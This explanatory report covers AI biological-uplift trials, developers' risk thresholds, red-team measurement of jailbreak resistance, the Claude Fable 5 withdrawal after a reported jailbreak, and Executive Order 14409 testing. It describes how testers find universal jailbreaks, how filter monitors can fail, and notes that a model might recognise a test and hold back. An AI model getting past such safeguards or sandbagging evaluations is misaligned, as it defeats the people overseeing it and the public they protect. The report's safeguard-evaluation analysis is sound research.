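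The best explanation is that the studies measured different outcomes. A feasible protocol is text, which language models are best at producing, so a novice could in principle copy out a model's answer. In the laboratory, the novice has to carry out the answer by hand, notice mistakes and keep going for weeks. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them things that written advice did not. The models also often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong materials, and novices couldn't catch these mistakes. As a result, the AI group was no more likely to ask for the right materials, although it asked for materials sooner.

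Brent and McKelvey (2025), cited by Anterola and colleagues, questioned whether practical skill is such a strong barrier, arguing that models can already guide users through this kind of laboratory work. Hong and colleagues' trial doesn't contradict the claim that models can give such guidance, but most novices in it with access to mid-2025 models did not succeed.

Skill at using AI probably matters too, though the evidence conflicts. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a link. AISI found that heavier users did better. This could be partly because people who persist with an experiment have more occasions to ask for help and are more likely to finish anyway.

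The comparison group can also distort a result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now include AI answers, that participants may use AI tools at home, and that people who share a laboratory can copy each other. All three would make uplift look smaller. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the computers they provided. Four people in the internet group admitted they had occasionally used AI for study, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, RAND's work on trial methods identifies recruitment, realism and statistical power as the main difficulties.

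Romero-Severson and colleagues go further, arguing that people and settings vary too much for significance tests to be the main aim, and that researchers should record in detail where and how AI helps. They also want tasks that few people can complete without AI, because a task that most of the control group can do leaves little room to measure uplift. But tasks can also be too hard. So few people in either group completed Hong and colleagues' core tasks that the comparison had little statistical power. Dividing tasks into separate stages that everyone can attempt, another of the pilot's recommendations, would ease both problems.

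None of these trials is a good guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting problems, rose from about 35% for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues. Hong and colleagues say their results should not be used as a worst-case estimate. Still, the gap between written answers and laboratory results shows that what novices can do may not rise as much as scores on question sets.

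### From a result to a threshold

Anterola and colleagues found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their lower biological thresholds at roughly the same point, where a model could meaningfully help people with limited training or resources. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a higher threshold, which Google DeepMind lacks, for models that could help experts develop new and more dangerous weapons or, in OpenAI's case, carry out the whole process without people.

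None of the three defines how much help is enough, and the frameworks use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. A trial whose control group uses today's internet makes a different comparison, because its baseline includes anything people have put online since 2021.

In its trials of help with expert-level work, Anthropic at one point treated a doubling of scores relative to the control group as a warning sign. Scores with Claude Opus 4 were 1.82 times those of the control group, and scores with Opus 4.5 were 1.97 times as high. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so Anterola and colleagues warn that both the rise and the fall may be noise. A model that recognised the test might also have held back. These limitations make the 0.03 gap between Opus 4.5's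 result and the threshold meaningless.

Anthropic's April 2026 framework no longer specifies in advance which test results would count. Instead, it calls for a convincing argument that the model doesn't significantly raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. Anthropic has admitted that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes its lower threshold. It also said that many models already pass the higher one if its wording is read literally, and that it would probably revise the text.

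Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, propose fixing the rule before the trial begins. Their framework defines who counts as a non-expert, which threats the trial covers and what counts as "material" uplift. They tried it on an unreleased model with 527 participants, who wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group worked without AI, another used AI from the start, and a third wrote a plan without AI on the first day and improved it with AI on the second. Experts then scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which had involved AI.

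Uplift counts as material if, on at least one of these scores, the difference is statistically significant and equals at least 10% of the scale (10 percentage points for a likelihood). The significance threshold is stricter than usual because there are many scores to compare. Both conditions must hold for plans written with AI from the start and for plans improved with AI later.

In biology, with 139 participants, the model gave no material uplift. Experts nevertheless rated its instruction as expert-level in 19% of the novices' plans, above the framework's 10% limit for that measure. Only the radiological results met the test for material uplift. Amazon then added safeguards, and in a repeat of the trial the model no longer exceeded the limits.

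Fixing the rule in advance stops a developer from choosing a convenient one afterwards, but this rule has weaknesses. No group spent a second day improving its plans without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. The 10-point minimum also suits common outcomes better than rare ones. If AI raised the estimated chance of a successful attack from 2% to 8%, the change would fall below the minimum, although the risk would have quadrupled. That change would meet Anthropic's doubling criterion, but so would a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. Every likelihood is also an expert's guess, because nobody can test the plans by carrying them out.

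Developers have taken precautions without waiting for proof. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its lower threshold, "High", but it decided to treat the reasoning version as if it did. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule the risk out. Under this approach, a trial like Hong and colleagues' offers little reassurance, because its interval includes more than a doubling of the success rate.

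The companies have since applied the lower threshold routinely. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biological and chemical risk. It found that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model specialised in biology, also met the High threshold but not the higher one, "Critical". In July 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 between its lower and higher thresholds. Google DeepMind had judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the lower threshold.

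Developers make these decisions, but government testers contribute evidence to some of them. AISI assesses models against the developers' thresholds. One of Anthropic's system cards (the documents that accompany a model's release) lists ten kinds of biological test, including red-teaming with CAISI.

The higher threshold is now the difficult one to assess. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. The published trials help little with this assessment because they tested novices, while the higher threshold concerns people who already have training and a laboratory.

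## Tests of safeguards, and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic warned that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups. On 9 June 2026 the company released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters meant to block dangerous requests, so the release's safety depended largely on those filters. Three days later the US government restricted access because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Fable 5 had seemed unusually hard to jailbreak in tests, but nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model.

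### How testers measure safeguards

The easiest measure is the share of harmful requests that a model answers in full. It mostly reflects what a casual user would get, and it doesn't show whether the answers are correct. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so testers also need to send harmless requests to see how much legitimate work the safeguards block.

Testers can also run known jailbreaks and report how often they work, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. This shows whether a developer has kept up with published attacks, but not how well the model would resist a new one.

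The most demanding measure is how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. It comes closest to what a serious attacker would face, but it depends on who the expert is and which attacks they already know. It also covers only the time needed to find the first jailbreak. The finder can reuse or share that jailbreak until the developer blocks it, so later attackers may not need to find their own.

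A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one behaviour, but testers differ on what makes a jailbreak universal. UK AISI looks for universal jailbreaks that also get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The research organisation FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one field, such as chemical weapons. By that rule, a jailbreak that worked 70% of the time in every field would not count, although it would be very useful to an attacker.

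### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's best-known safeguard result compares two leading models released six months apart. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the areas developers safeguard most heavily. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and more than seven hours for the other, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

The ratio compares different kinds of work, because the 10 minutes cover only finding and exploiting a publicly known weakness in the first model, while the second model required a new attack. Seven hours is still only a day's work for a specialist, though AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

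Safeguards improved, but unevenly. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the head of AISI's red team, put the time needed to find a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Some recent systems were vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, and models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. A developer's good result on biology is therefore weak evidence about its defences against hacking requests.

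More capable models are not reliably harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of science knowledge, with their resistance in a public attack competition. GPQA scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort a developer puts into building and testing them. A more capable model can be easier to attack if the separate model that monitors it is too weak to interpret the text it checks.

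By the end of 2025, AISI had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested. It says safeguards are still useful because making the strongest and most widely used models hard to misuse gives defenders longer to prepare before the same abilities become cheap and freely available.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested the flagship models of four companies in July 2026. The tests covered cyberattacks and four kinds of weapon: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, plus 500 that experts had put together.

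| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

An attacker can get past the safeguards of the first two models at low cost, and anyone stopped by one company's safeguards can try another company's model. Progress within a single company can also be uneven. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four fields.

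FAR.AI has turned these tests into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must not give reliable, practical help with these weapons or with cyberattacks in response to any known or easily discovered version of the jailbreaks in the set. Timm and colleagues intend the standard as a minimum, so a model that meets it may still be insecure. A model that fails it lacks defences that other companies already use and have publicly described.

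### Why "none found" depends on the search

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random combinations of techniques were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of those the experts chose from the same collection. A small random test could easily have found no universal jailbreaks.

The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also need careful interpretation. After no successes in 1,000 random trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate still extends to about 0.4%. If the sample was representative of the 100 million combinations, nearly 400,000 of them could work. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target model's responses, which can be powerful but are often more complex and expensive.

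GPT-5.5 may be an example of what a different tester can find. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it. But *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star in May, described how AISI's red team had recently got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours. This was probably GPT-5.5, which had come out in April. The two results may not contradict each other, since hacking tips do not necessarily amount to a universal jailbreak, but they give very different impressions of how secure the model was.

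### The release of Fable 5

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. It released Fable 5 less than three months later, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out. It gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software.

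Fable 5's cyber filters work in two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A small detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. If it flags something suspicious, a separate AI model helps decide whether to block the request. In most of Anthropic's products, the older and less capable Opus 4.8 then answers instead.

The filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With a wider margin, a jailbreak has to get further past the filters before it reaches anything dangerous, but ordinary programmers more often get a worse model than the one they asked for. Anthropic also started keeping customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

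Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, the browser exploit test, show the level of hacking ability that Fable 5's filters had to restrict. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 captured 78% of the flags, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's filters were triggered in 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. This is a good result for detecting open hacking work, but it doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks, because nobody was trying to disguise the work.

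Anthropic relied on testers who were trying to break the safeguards. ITPro quoted the company as saying that an external bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Specialist red-teaming organisations had not found one either. Anthropic put the total testing time at thousands of hours, including work by the US government, AISI and its own staff.

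How much reassurance 1,000 hours should give is partly a matter of arithmetic. If testers find a universal jailbreak once every H hours on average, and their chances are the same in every hour, the probability of finding none in t hours is

P(none) = e^(−t/H).

For 1,000 hours, this probability is 37% if H is 1,000 and 5% if H is about 330. The bounty is therefore fairly good evidence that people like its participants would need more than 330 hours on average. It doesn't show how long a better-prepared team would need, since specialists get more done in an hour than newcomers do.

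AISI's team made partial progress towards a universal jailbreak much faster. On the day of the release, Davies wrote that within a few hours of getting access, AISI had developed a jailbreak that extracted harmful answers to single questions. After two more days, the team could sometimes also get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task using tools. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes AISI as calling this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak.

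Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak was still accurate, but AISI's result makes it much less reassuring, because the team made enough progress towards one to report in about three days. The several-step result matters most, since a real attack takes a long series of actions. The public record doesn't show whether the team would have found a universal jailbreak with another week.

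After the launch, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed a public claim that the model had been jailbroken. 0DIN, which collects jailbreaks through its own bug bounty, counted 11 from its existing catalogue that worked on Fable 5 within hours of the release. 0DIN has a commercial interest in a high number, and the count doesn't show how much each jailbreak unlocks. Still, it shows why developers can't take "no universal jailbreak" to mean that their filters stop everything they should.

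### The order of 12 June

The finding that alarmed the government came from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business. Its researchers found a way past the filters and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). SiliconANGLE, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally warned the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and other officials.

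At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available.

The Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to require a licence for distributing the model. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo to the commerce secretary, said this appeared to be "a significant new application" of export controls to AI. Export controls were poorly suited to the problem, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The order stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because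 Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users. As Anthropic described it, the order would also have covered any AISI testers who were not American.

### The dispute

The government based its case on national security and Anthropic's behaviour. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or take it offline, and that Amodei had declined. A senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

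The shutdown had a security rationale as well as annoyance with Anthropic behind it. Fable 5 runs on the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept that ability from the public. If officials believed that the filters had a flaw and that Anthropic would not fix it, a temporary shutdown was a cautious choice. The warning also came from a company with a commercial interest in keeping the model online.

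Anthropic gave its account the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the order contained no details of the concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said that in the demonstration it had reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The statement does not mention the request that Sacks described.

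The company said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts.

Many security professionals took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter calling for an end to the controls, which Fortune (2026) reported had about 100 signatories, including people from Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Sophos. They argued that defenders were losing the best tools "without a good reason" while Chinese models were improving quickly. According to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026), they thought the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them.

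The signatories know how defenders use such models, so their letter is good evidence of the harm the order caused. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because people could sign without having tested it. The order also caused harm abroad. The British MP Tom Tugendhat said that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, and a European Commission spokesman said that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

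### The return

The government allowed Mythos 5 back first, on 26 June, for selected American organisations. Mythos 5 had fewer cyber safeguards than Fable 5, so the decision depended on trust in the users. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, credited the talks with "significant progress" in a letter to Anthropic. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

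In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter with the government's help. The company says that the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The second claim matters because people can retry. If each attempt independently had a 99% chance of failing, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But repeated attempts also give the developer more chances to notice the user.

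Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place at the time of the order. In that case, the order must have been based on the specific finding, or on Anthropic's response to it, more than on a general judgment that the safeguards were weak.

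The fix inconvenienced ordinary users. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter more often flagged harmless coding and debugging. Days after the model returned, some users also complained that it wouldn't answer basic biology questions. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the settlement between the company and the administration as a "fragile truce".

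FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after these changes, and found no universal jailbreaks. This result therefore can't show whether the safeguards were strong enough in June.

### What result would justify withdrawal

A useful test for whether to withdraw a model is what a jailbreak gives an attacker that they could not get elsewhere. If the existence of a jailbreak were enough, every system AISI had tested by the end of 2025 would have had to be withdrawn.

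Anthropic's main argument was that Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. If Anthropic is right, attackers could get the same help from another company's model on the day Fable 5 was withdrawn.

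But tasks that weaker models can also do can't show whether the jailbreak exposed Mythos 5's special abilities. That would require results on harder tasks, which weaker models usually fail. Exploiting the Firefox browser is one such task. In an Anthropic test, Mythos 5 without safeguards produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that the jailbreak exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but the only comparisons it described were on the tasks in Amazon's report.

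After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
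- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

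If Anthropic's account is correct, Amazon's jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. AISI's would probably score higher for capability gain and breadth, because it sometimes worked on multi-step tasks. It would probably score low for discoverability, because finding it took a specialist team and AISI did not publish the method.

The scale gives companies and governments a common way to describe jailbreaks, which they lacked in June. But it measures capability gain relative to what is already available, so each new model on the market lowers the score of jailbreaks in the others. If five companies each released a model with the same weakness, the weakness would hardly count from the second model onwards, even though attackers had gained a great deal overall. Anthropic also drafted the scale just after a dispute in which it had a large stake. The company promised to begin countermeasures at once against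 the most severe jailbreaks, but it did not commit to withdrawing a model at any level.

A strong case for withdrawal would need a jailbreak that meets three conditions: it reliably gives help that weaker models can't, it does so on enough steps of an attack to matter, and the developer can't or won't block it quickly. Amazon's finding, as publicly described, does not meet the first. The government's best argument concerns the third, because safeguards on a released model depend on the developer's willingness to repair them. That argument holds only if Amodei refused a reasonable request, which the two sides' public accounts don't settle. AISI's result came closer to meeting the first two conditions, but SiliconANGLE could not establish whether it had influenced the order.

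### Later releases

The next major American release went through the government first. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The wider release followed in July. This order avoids the worst feature of the Fable case, in which customers built a new model into their work and lost access to it three days later.

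Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will assign technical staff to work with the evaluators, provide computing power for their tests, and tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks. It also opened a programme on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne for reports about Fable 5 and began setting up a team to watch for them around the clock.

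These promises extend an existing practice, since the US government had already helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Earlier access is probably the most valuable change, if it happens, because it would give testers like AISI's more than a few days. It would not prevent a repeat on its own, since the jailbreak that led to the order surfaced after the release.

Anthropic has also changed how it reports its results. For Fable 5, it emphasised that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. For the successor, Fable 5.1, it wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". If "critical" has the same meaning as in the draft scale, this statement does not rule out jailbreaks of high severity, one level below. Fable 5.1 is better at cyber tasks than Fable 5, so Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin, though the new model's filters wrongly block fewer requests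 than Fable 5's did at launch.

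## The classified US tests under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. The order was meant to give the government a regular way to examine such models before release. It sets up classified tests of hacking ability and lets the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking and electronic spying agency, decide which models need extra attention. The government has kept the tests, the threshold and the rules for taking part secret, and the public knows about the process mainly from the order's text, a lawsuit, politicians' letters and reporters' unnamed sources.

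### What the order creates

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a framework for companies and a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Officials must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order doesn't define.

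The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. A bank or a power company could then use the model to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems before the public, including criminals, can use the model.

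The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come weeks before the public release that news reports often count from. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still comply with the text. The full period contains about 21 working days, which is roughly the length described as appropriate in the EU's Code of Practice and far more than AISI had for two recent Claude models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days.

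The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. The wording is unclear about whether this means setting the threshold, judging individual models, or both. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role, and the order doesn't name CAISI. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company isn't guaranteed to learn how its own model did.

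Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This limits only what officials can do under section 3, and the Commerce Department used a different power, export control, against Fable 5. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that this happened before the classified tests could have started. A developer can therefore refuse to take part without breaking any rule in the order, but it can't be sure that the government won't use other powers against its model.

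### Cyber ability only

The order does not mention biology. As written, it would cover OpenAI's biology model GPT-Rosalind-5.5 only if the model was also good enough at hacking. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a broader proposal from the same month that would require outside testing for four risks, including biological weapons and loss of control of AI systems.

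The gap is probably smaller in practice. The best general-purpose models tend to be strong in both hacking and biology, and the order doesn't stop agencies from testing a covered model's knowledge of biology once they have access. CAISI also has its own agreements with developers. But the order doesn't require anyone to set a biological threshold, so a biology model with little hacking skill could go through the whole process unnoticed.

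### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been completed by the 1 August deadline. The official did not immediately say what the government would measure or how it would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

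The next day, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended a meeting about the framework in Washington, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Sources told Axios that the administration planned to give the details only to companies that take part (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

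The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework is not. When reporters asked for it, the White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, sued four agencies on 1 September to obtain the framework's text, the names of the participants, the legal basis, and the criteria for deciding who gets access to models.

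The lawsuit has revealed little. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the text was still unpublished. By 15 September, the government had handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found almost nothing in them except redactions and the names of two officials involved. The National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

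The best public description of the rules therefore comes from unnamed sources, who told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. They added that the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". If this is accurate, the framework is narrower than the order, which makes no exception for open-weight models. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, but the benchmarks the order calls for measure only hacking.

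Leaving out open-weight models is the most questionable of these choices. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so testing before release matters more than it does for a closed model. AISI and CAISI showed that such testing is feasible when they assessed Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights.

The administration may have had a commercial reason for the exemption. In August the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted American open-source AI to become a leading choice around the world (Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026)). There is also a security argument. Open-weight models have been several months behind the best closed models at hacking, so tests of closed models give officials some warning of what will soon be freely available. That warning is less useful if the people who need to prepare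 can't see the results.

### How voluntary the process is

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains the order to members of Congress. It says a voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the definition of a covered model were too narrow, or the review were too short. The order also provides no new money for the work.

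Secrecy makes the first problem worse. Companies that officials did not brief may stay out because they know too little about what they would be joining, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Those that join may face more probing questions about a model's design and training data.

Other critics think the scheme is voluntary in name only. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that it was a "de facto licensing regime". Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute made a narrower point, quoted in Breaking Defense (2026): "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order attaches no penalty to the label, but customers, insurers or other officials might treat a covered model differently.

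The government was already reviewing models before release without the framework. Forlini reports that it worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out in July, and that Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. The companies evidently saw a benefit in cooperating, or a danger in refusing after what had happened to Anthropic.

On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) claimed in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He named no sources or models. These may include Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were already public knowledge. If officials have also blocked models that never became public, the bar on licensing limits the government much less than it appears to.

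Two days later, the NSA said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It was responding to reports that it had asked companies to pause research into breaking encryption. Reviewing models before release is a separate matter, so VandeHei's claim about rejected models remains unconfirmed.

### The NSA as tester and user

The NSA's role followed a dispute over who should do the testing. In May, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about it, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The same month, Democratic congressman Jim Himes argued that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, because the government's best computing talent works there (Defense One, 2026).

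The agency's staff break into well-defended networks for a living, so they can probably judge better than most outsiders whether a model's work would be useful in a real attack. They also know about foreign attackers' methods and about flaws that no public benchmark could include. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack the best models in tests. That is probably too strong, since CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations, though with far fewer resources than the NSA.

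On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government machines, or receiving a model for security tests. Kosiba didn't name the companies involved or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model, so his remarks don't show that the programme was running by then.

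The evidence about the NSA and Mythos is second-hand. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported in April that the NSA and CAISI had access to Mythos Preview and that CISA did not. In May Defense One reported that the NSA was testing the model. Defense One also cites current and former officials who told the New York Times that by August the agency was using versions of Mythos experimentally. They said it was testing the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The NSA has published no results, so these reports show only that it has had the model and what it wanted to learn.

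The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It wants models that are good at hacking for its own work, and it decides which models are good enough at hacking to be covered. It might prefer a low threshold because that would give it early access to more models, or it might play down a danger to keep a useful tool on the market. Nothing public suggests that it has done either, but outsiders cannot check.

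The NSA is in an especially awkward position with Anthropic because it belongs to the Defense Department, which labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to relax some restrictions on military use. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. Anthropic may therefore hesitate to hand over an unreleased model, even though the NSA has an exception that lets it keep using the company's technology.

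### CAISI after the order

CAISI had seemed to be gaining influence in May, when it signed testing agreements with three more companies. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI would continue its internal tests. Gizmodo, relaying the report, adds that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

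Although the report relied on unnamed sources, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, took it seriously enough to ask the administration on 26 June to let CAISI publish as much as possible. In his *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement. He argued that the two bodies could work together and that CAISI's public findings helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

CAISI was also losing its leaders. Collin Burns, an AI researcher, lasted four days as its head in April. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director. This account comes from an August letter by Ro Khanna, a Democrat on the House committee on China's ruling party (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna wrote that many people attributed Burns's removal to the administration's hostility towards his former employer,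 Anthropic. He first writes that Fall resigned, but later cites reports that the White House ousted him.

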